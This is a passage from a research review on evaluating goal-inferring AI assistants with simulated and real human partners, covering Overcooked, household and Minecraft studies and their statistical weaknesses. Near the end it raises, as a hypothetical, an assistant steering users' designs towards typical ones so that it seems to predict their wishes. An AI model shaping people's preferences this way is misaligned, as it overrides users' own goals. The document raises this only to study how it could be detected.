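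| Planner told the true goal | 59.3 | 0.61 |

The helper trained with the penalty from the start learned to do very little, much like the idle PPO assistants in Minecraft. Adding the penalty later worked better, raising helping necessity from 0.46 to 0.50 while barely changing the number of completed tasks.

That gain is small, and the measure is unclear. In the printed formula, a failed task counts as 0, so helping necessity can't be higher than the share of tasks completed. Yet the best of the trained helpers has a helping necessity of 0.498 and a completion rate of 0.483. Cao and colleagues must have calculated one of the two figures differently.

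The test also left out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the partner could finish alone, so it doesn't show whether the helper can recognize someone who needs no help. The partner's goals change during an episode, but they are successive steps of one task, and she never decides to do a different task.

Cao and colleagues say the penalty represents the partner's feelings, since people may resent help with things they can do themselves. Some people do, but others are happy to have someone fetch a cup they could have reached. The simulated partner has no reaction to unneeded help, so the test measures how well the helper follows the researchers' assumption about what people want.

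CHAIC has more varied physical limits. One partner is a child who can reach no higher than 1.5 metres, another uses a wheelchair and can't get past obstacles, another has one-sixth of the usual strength, and another is walking a bicycle. When a partner tries something beyond her limits, the attempt succeeds with probability

exp(−δ/α) / β

where δ is how far the attempt exceeds the limit, and α and β are constants. A failed attempt is useful evidence, because it reveals both what she wants and why she may need help to get it.

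Handwritten rules control the partner's decisions. For example, she picks up the nearest object she wants, and she heads for the destination if she is carrying something and less than a quarter of the time is left. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the partners' behaviour less diverse and suggest using language models instead.

Both benchmarks limit what a partner can do without changing much about how she decides. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years will probably have arranged her home and habits around it. A simulated partner that follows the usual rules until an action fails has no such habits for an assistant to learn to work with.

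### Partners who react to the assistant

Real people learn how an assistant behaves while they work with it. In the Cramped Room kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when somebody was in the way. People learned this and moved aside, but the cloned partner couldn't. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is partly why their assistants differed less with people than with the clone. Testing with a partner that never adapts can therefore underrate an inflexible but predictable assistant.

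It can also penalize an assistant for communicating through its movements. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give the example of a person and an AI agent who need a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. They can't talk, and each has to fetch one of the two. Suppose the distances are as follows (the numbers are invented):

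| | Steps to the hydrant | Steps to the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 5 |
| AI agent | 3 | 9 |

If the person always goes to the nearest tool, the agent should fetch the extinguisher, and the pair will be ready after 9 steps. But if she watches the agent, it can head for the hydrant at once. She might take one step towards the hydrant, notice where the agent is going and turn back for the extinguisher, and they would be ready after 7 steps. With a simulated person who never reacts, the same plan could take 13 steps, because the agent would have to turn round after she had reached the hydrant. A test with that partner would favour sending the agent for the extinguisher, even though sending it for the hydrant can be faster with a person who reacts.

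Yu and colleagues model how a person interprets the agent. They assume that she starts with a probability λ(g) for each goal g the agent might have, and updates it from the agent's moves:

B(g | moves so far) ∝ λ(g) × ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

This is inverse planning with the roles reversed, since the person is now inferring the agent's goal. The policy π describes how she expects someone pursuing g to act. One version uses the optimal policy, and another uses a behaviour clone in case she expects the agent to move as imperfectly as a person would.

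The researchers also rewarded some agents for moves that make their goals easier to guess under this model. They tested the agents with nearly 1,000 online participants in a game on an 8 × 8 grid, where the two players score only if they reach matching symbols without colliding. Agents that took people's beliefs into account did better with real players than agents that did not. The same belief model could give O-WAH or the Minecraft game a partner that infers what the assistant is trying to do, although neither player in the grid game is helping the other with a hidden goal.

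A partner's reactions to an assistant can also produce situations too rare to affect an average score. In 2021, Knott and colleagues addressed this for Overcooked-AI with robustness tests modelled on software unit tests. Each test puts the assistant in an unusual situation, or pairs it with an unusual partner, and checks whether it does something reasonable. The tests revealed differences between assistants that mostly did not show up in average reward. They are also easier to write than a realistic simulated person, because a designer can test how an assistant handles a partner who stands in a doorway without predicting how often people do that. But the tests can cover only the problems their designers thought of.

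### Recorded users and simulated users

Nathani and colleagues argue that recordings of real people can't replace simulated ones in tests of assistants that offer help unprompted. What a user does next depends on what the assistant has just done, and a recording can't change in response.

Suppose a recording shows a woman adding soap to her shopping list five minutes after her roommate asked for it. An assistant that suggests soap after two minutes has guessed her intention correctly. But the recording can't show whether she would have accepted the suggestion, been annoyed by it or checked the roommate's message first. It also can't show what she would have done with any time it saved her.

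The argument is convincing for measuring help, but recordings are still good for measuring inference. *GUIDE*, for example, used recordings of real novices to show that models often failed to notice when someone needed help. Recorded behaviour is real, but nobody can interact with it. A simulated user can accept a proposal and carry on from there, though her decision may not be one a person would make.

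Nathani and colleagues make PARE's simulated user more realistic by limiting what she can see and do. To send a message, for example, she has to open the app and find the conversation, while the assistant can send it with a direct command. She also can't see what the assistant does in the background. These limits make her use the phone more like a person would. But whether she accepts the right proposals from the assistant depends more on the language model that plays her and on its instructions to be strict.

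Language models can avoid some of the limits of planners and clones. They can talk, refuse help and explain why, and they don't need a separate program for every household task. But a model that plays a user normally starts with a written description of what the user wants, so it can answer questions about the goal more readily than a person who is still making up her mind. It may also be more patient than a person and pay more attention to what the assistant writes. All three differences would make an assistant that asks a lot of questions look better than it is.

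Another risk arises when similar models play both the user and the assistant. In *π-BENCH*, GPT-5.4 played the users and was also one of the assistants tested. Two copies of a model may interpret each other's wording unusually easily, which would be a milder form of the problem in *OvercookedV2*, where agents that had trained together used signals that unfamiliar partners couldn't follow.

Realism did matter in Suh and colleagues' experiment with conversational assistants, where training brought a detectable benefit only when the simulated user had learned from real people's messages. Partners based on human data also produced better assistants in Minecraft. But real people made the final judgement in Suh and colleagues' experiment, so its result doesn't depend on how well one simulated user stands in for another.

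Their result concerns simulated users as training partners. A benchmark instead needs simulated users that produce the same ranking of assistants as real people would. To check this, researchers could give the same tasks and assistants to simulated and real users and compare the success rates. If the simulated users were too easy to please and inflated every assistant's success rate by 10 percentage points, the ranking would still be right. But if they inflated the rates only of assistants that ask many questions, the wrong assistant could rank first.

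## Studies with real people

A comparison with simulated partners is only useful if the assistant that does best is also more helpful to people. Researchers have checked this in Overcooked, the simulated apartments and Minecraft. The assistants that did well in simulation usually did well with people too, but the size of their lead often changed, and most of the studies were too small to measure it precisely.

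### A smaller lead in Overcooked

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a user study. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three assistants. One assistant had trained by self-play, another in a population of agents, and the third with a model that imitated human players. The researchers compared the points each pair earned in 400-step games.

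The assistant that trained with the clone beat both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its lead was statistically significant, with p = 0.01 against self-play and p below 0.01 against population training. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistants were equally good.) In some kitchens, people scored more with this assistant than pairs of people scored together.

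The user study therefore supports the simulated ranking, but the lead of the assistant trained with the clone was smaller than with the human proxy, perhaps because people learned to work around the other assistants' habits and the proxy did not. In Coordination Ring, for example, the self-play and population agents usually acted as if everyone would travel in one direction, and kept colliding with a person coming the other way until the person gave in. The assistant trained with the clone was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to the soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

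The lead may be smaller simply because people and the proxy played with different versions of the assistants. After the user study, the researchers improved their training settings and updated the simulated results, but they didn't repeat the study with people.

They also removed 41 games before the analysis, between 11 and 15 for each of the three assistants. In some, the player had done nothing or the game had ended early. In many others, people had mostly watched the assistant or got in its way, apparently to test its limits. With every game included, the lead over population training was still significant, but the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Excluding players who did nothing is reasonable, but excluding those who tested the assistant's limits is harder to justify, since people are likely to do the same with a new assistant at home.

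The p-values may also be too small, because the analysis seems to have treated every game as an independent observation, although each person could contribute five. Someone who is good at video games will tend to score well in every kitchen, so a second game from the same person adds less information than a game from someone new. If the correlation between a person's games were 0.3, five games by one person would provide about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 2.3 games by different people.

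### Where people and cloned players disagreed

Yu and colleagues, who developed hidden-utility self-play (HSP), tested it with 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30, over 90% of whom had never played Overcooked. The researchers assigned 12 people to each of five kitchens, and everyone played with four assistants: HSP, FCP, *maximum entropy population-based training* (MEP) and *TrajDiv*. MEP is a variant of FCP that rewards variety among the practice partners, and TrajDiv encourages variety in a different way.

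The researchers made the assistants wait seven steps before each action because people in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner that left them little to contribute. Simulated partners would not have revealed this problem, because they don't feel discomfort.

Participants first played freely, for as long as they liked, and ranked the assistants by how helpful they were. Then they played 24 games in which they tried to score as highly as possible. The scores in Counter Circuit differed noticeably from those with the cloned players. These are the averages for the assistant's first starting position:

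| Assistant in Counter Circuit | With cloned players | With people |
|---|---|---|
| TrajDiv | 60.1 | 112.6 |
| FCP | 95.9 | 127.7 |
| MEP | 108.8 | 136.9 |
| HSP | 107.4 | 158.0 |

HSP and MEP had scored about the same with the cloned players. With people, HSP scored 21 points more than MEP, or about one extra soup per game. The best plan in this kitchen was to pass onions across the counter, and only HSP could do this from both sides.

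Tests with scripted partners had predicted this result better than tests with the clones. With a scripted partner that puts onions on the middle counter, HSP scored 149.3 and MEP 112.1. Testing with a simple script that has one relevant habit can evidently be more informative than testing with a model of average human play. Yu and colleagues found that the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range of human games, measured by how much of the cooking and delivering each player did.

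In Asymmetric Advantages, HSP outscored FCP when paired with the clones, but people scored about the same with both (336.0 with HSP and 339.3 with FCP from the first position). Yu and colleagues say the pairs reached the highest possible scores in this kitchen and in Coordination Ring. If so, both kitchens are too easy to reveal differences between the assistants when the partner is a person.

HSP's clearest win was in *Many Orders*, a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of soup. HSP averaged 382.5 points there, while the other three methods scored between 317 and 324. It took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the others mostly ignored.

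In Distant Tomato, HSP's large lead over FCP with a scripted tomato cook disappeared when the partners were people trying to score highly. From the first position, HSP averaged 331.6 and FCP 351.3, a small difference compared with the variation between games. People who want points can make onion soup, which is the behavior FCP is prepared for. But when someone started a tomato soup, HSP was the only assistant that correctly added tomatoes to the partly filled pot, averaging 1.41 per game.

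Participants still agreed that HSP was the best partner in this kitchen. They had been free to cook what they liked when they ranked the assistants, so the ranking tested help with a private preference better than the score did.

People ranked HSP first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they preferred MEP. This is surprising, because people's main complaint in that kitchen was that the players blocked each other, and the researchers report that only HSP made way. But with 12 people per kitchen, a small preference can easily be due to chance. The researchers calculated preference as the share of people who ranked one assistant above another, minus the share who ranked it below. If seven people prefer MEP and five prefer HSP, MEP leads by 0.17, and if one of the seven switched, the two would tie.

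### Real people in the simulated apartments

Puig and colleagues tested the original Watch-And-Help with people, recording objective measures and ratings of the assistants. They also asked people to judge how realistic the simulated partner's recorded actions looked, and found no significant difference from plans made by humans.

That suggests the simulated partner doesn't behave in obviously odd ways, such as walking in circles, but it isn't a strong test of the partner. A viewer can tell whether fetching a second plate looks sensible, but not whether the partner does it as often as people do, and the fork example showed that this frequency matters a lot.

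For Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues recruited 10 people who had never seen the system and ran 40 trials on 10 of the test episodes. In each trial, a participant did the task alone or with one of three assistants. These were NOPA and two planners, one that pursues the single most likely goal and one with a random goal. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

The three assistants ranked in the same order with real people as with the simulated partner. This supports the simulated ranking only weakly, because three assistants can finish in six orders, so random results would match it one time in six. The random-goal planner was also easy to outperform.

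If the trials were divided evenly, each combination of episode and condition had only one trial. The person who did a task alone may then not have been the person who did it with NOPA, so the speedup can reflect differences between people as well as the effect of help. Suppose a person and NOPA finish a task in 40 steps. The speedup is 0.5 if the person who worked alone needed 60 steps, but only about 0.13 if that person needed 45.

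#### Why a p-value of 0.40 does not show equality

Puig and colleagues also compared the speedup NOPA gave people with the speedup it gave the simulated partner on the same 10 episodes. They found no significant difference (t(9) = 0.87, p = 0.40), but this test can't show that the simulated partner is a good substitute for a person.

The value t is the average difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the study. If d is the average difference, the standard error is d / 0.87. With 10 episodes, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from

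d − 2.26 × d / 0.87 ≈ −1.6d to d + 2.26 × d / 0.87 ≈ 3.6d

The data are consistent with no true difference, but also with one 3.6 times as large as the difference observed. For example, if NOPA's measured speedup had been 0.1 lower with people, the true speedup could be anywhere from 0.36 lower to 0.16 higher.

A study with only 10 episodes usually misses even substantial effects. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the differences between episodes. A smaller true difference will often produce a p-value like 0.40.

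To show that people and the planner give practically the same result, the researchers would have to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, such as 0.1 in speedup, and run enough episodes for the whole confidence interval to fall within that range. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many episodes, so this could require a much larger study.

### MindZero with twelve students

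Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero with 12 students from Johns Hopkins University, in sessions of about an hour. The students worked on four household tasks from the simulated test set, either alone or with an assistant. The assistants used the same helping planner and differed only in the language model that inferred the goal. The table shows the average number of steps:

| Task | Alone | Untrained Qwen3 (4 billion) | The same model after MindZero training | Gemini-3-Flash |
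|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four tasks. The trained model saved steps on all four and outperformed the untrained model on each. A paired test on the per-task speedups gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference between the two models, so the benefit of training appears to carry over to people, even in this small study.

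The speedups were also very close to those with the simulated partner, which were 2.3% before training and 19.1% after. But the study is too imprecise to establish such a close match. The trained model's speedup has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, and with only four tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0% to 40%.

Gemini-3-Flash scored higher than MindZero with people, reversing their order in simulation, where Gemini scored 17.7%. Neither result shows which is better. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.24 for the comparison with people. A one-sided test on their per-task figures reproduces this value, while a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives about 0.49. Gemini led by 3.7 points on average, but the confidence interval runs from an 11-point lead for MindZero to a 19-point lead for Gemini. These results are too uncertain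 to support Zhang and colleagues' description of the two as comparable.

The standard errors match the variation between the four tasks. They don't measure how much the benefit varies from person to person, because the researchers averaged over people first. An assistant that greatly helps a hesitant player and annoys a quick one could have the same average as an assistant that helps both a little.

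### The same house five times

In the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues had every participant build the same house five times. After a practice build, participants built it once alone and once each with the assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), AssistanceZero and a human expert, in random order.

Everyone tried all four conditions, so the researchers could compare each person's results with that person's own. Differences in skill therefore matter much less than in Carroll and colleagues' study, where each person worked with only one assistant.

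Having people build the same house repeatedly can distort the comparison, because they get better at it. If each attempt took 10 fewer actions than the one before, and everyone built alone first and with AssistanceZero last, the assistant would appear to save 30 actions even if it did nothing. The random order spreads this advantage across the conditions, and some of the early learning happens in the practice round.

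People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They also rated it much more helpful than the SFT assistant:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

This result supports the simulated comparison, in which AssistanceZero also did far better than the SFT assistant. It is the best evidence that an assistant trained with a piKL partner can work with people, because AssistanceZero had not practised with any of the participants.

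Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful as the expert, which seems generous given the ratings. AssistanceZero scored 1.4 points above the SFT assistant and 0.9 points below the expert, so it closed about 60% of the gap between them.

The video in which a player corrects the height of the walls shows that AssistanceZero can act on a correction from a person, not only from the simulated partner it trained with. One video doesn't show how often it does so. Researchers could measure this by counting the corrections in all the recordings and checking how often the assistant's next few actions matched them.

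### What people's ratings measure

An assistant can save steps and still be unpleasant to work with, so it makes sense to ask people what they thought of it. But people can like an assistant that leads them into mistakes.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a study in which 210 people, about 42 in each of five conditions, judged proposed placements made with the help of an AI. They made the best decisions when the AI expressed its uncertainty or when they could see the board, but they found these two conditions the least smooth. With generic messages, they accepted almost every placement and found the exchange smoothest. They also rated the AI highest in that condition for understanding its human partner, at 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.24 when it expressed uncertainty.

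The result is a reason for caution in studies that rely on ratings, even though the task isn't a hidden-goal game. An assistant that says "I'm not sure which table you mean" interrupts the work, and people may rate it lower even when the question prevents a mistake. The Minecraft study avoids much of this problem because it also counts actions, and the two measures agree. In Yu and colleagues' study, rankings and scores disagreed about HSP in Distant Tomato, and the rankings were probably more informative. Neither kind of measure is reliable enough to replace the other.

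What the two partners can see also affects both. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) varied this with 40 people recruited online in the UK. Each person was either the *helper* or the *worker*, with an AI as their partner. In only half the sessions, the helper could see the worker's area and use the worker's actions as evidence of whether the two had understood each other.

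This comparison is useful for studying hidden-goal assistance because it separates what a helper learns from watching from what it learns through conversation. But with only 20 people in each viewing condition, the true effect would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only 10 people played each role in each viewing condition, so it would be even harder to tell whether human and AI helpers benefit equally from the view.

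### Short sessions and borrowed goals

The participants in these studies are a narrow group. Yu and colleagues' volunteers were 30 or younger, and Zhang and colleagues recruited students at their own university. Household assistants might be most useful to people who find housework difficult, but a healthy student moving an avatar with a mouse doesn't experience difficulties such as reaching a high shelf.

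The sessions were also short. Yu and colleagues planned about half an hour per person, and Zhang and colleagues' sessions took about an hour. In that time people can learn an assistant's simple habits, such as always turning left, but researchers can't find out whether people come to rely on it, stop checking its work or switch it off. Impressions after half an hour may also be better than they would be later because the assistant is new, or worse because people haven't yet learned how to work with it.

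Steps are also an incomplete measure of a person's effort. If the simulator waits for her next move, a participant may spend ten seconds working out why the assistant picked up a fork without adding any steps, though at home she would lose that time. An assistant that greatly reduces the number of steps could therefore reduce the time much less, or even make the task take longer.

The participants did not choose their own goals, which is the most important limitation of these studies as tests of hidden goals. In the household studies, the program gave people a task, and MindZero's interface also showed how much of it they had completed. In Minecraft, the player followed a blueprint of a house that someone else had built, though that person had been free to build whatever they liked.

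Researchers have good reason to assign goals. They can't compute how far a house is from the goal without knowing the goal, and they can't measure a speedup unless someone does the same task with and without help. If participants chose their own goals, every session would have a different one, and nobody could be certain what it was.

But an assigned goal removes several things that happen when people decide for themselves:

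- **Forming a wish.** Someone furnishing her own house may put down a few blocks to see how they look. A participant with a blueprint has no reason to do this, so her actions are a clearer guide to her goal than they would normally be.
- **Changing it.** Suppose the assistant builds a wall one block too high. A participant with a blueprint has to correct it. Someone building her own house might decide that she likes the higher ceiling, and the extra row would then have been good help.
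- **Defending it.** A person who cares about her design may resist an assistant that keeps building something more ordinary, or she may give in because arguing with it is tiring. With a fixed blueprint, giving in shows up as an error. With her own design, it could look like agreement.

The last possibility is the most worrying for an assistant that learns from typical houses. Such an assistant could appear to get better at predicting what people want because people have started to want what it predicts. None of the studies with assigned goals could detect this.

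The free-play part of Yu and colleagues' study comes closest to letting people pursue their own wishes, although the game offers only a few kinds of soup. Players can show that they prefer tomatoes, but they have little reason to care about that preference after the game.

In *WatchGuardian* (2025), a study from a different field, participants chose a habit that they really wanted to stop, such as touching their face, and a smartwatch reminded them when it detected the movement. Each user told the watch what to look for, so the study doesn't test goal inference, but it does show how people can change their behaviour in response to an assistant that watches them. One participant began to compete with the watch and resisted the urge "just so it wouldn't catch me". Others noticed that it missed small movements and tested what would set off a reminder.

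An assistant that treated all of this as ordinary evidence about the goal would draw the wrong conclusions. A person who touches her face slightly to test the sensor may still want to break the habit. In the assistance game, her policy πᴴ now depends on what she believes about the assistant and on whether she wants to outwit it. Participants given the blueprint or the list of plates and forks had much less reason to test or outwit the assistant.

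Minecraft would be a practical place to study people's own goals and would still allow some measurement. Participants could sketch a house before they start, build it with or without an assistant, and then mark which parts they would change. Comparing each house with its sketch would show how far the design had moved, and the group without an assistant would show how much people change their minds anyway. If designs moved further towards typical houses with the assistant, and people later wanted to undo those changes, the assistant would have been steering them.
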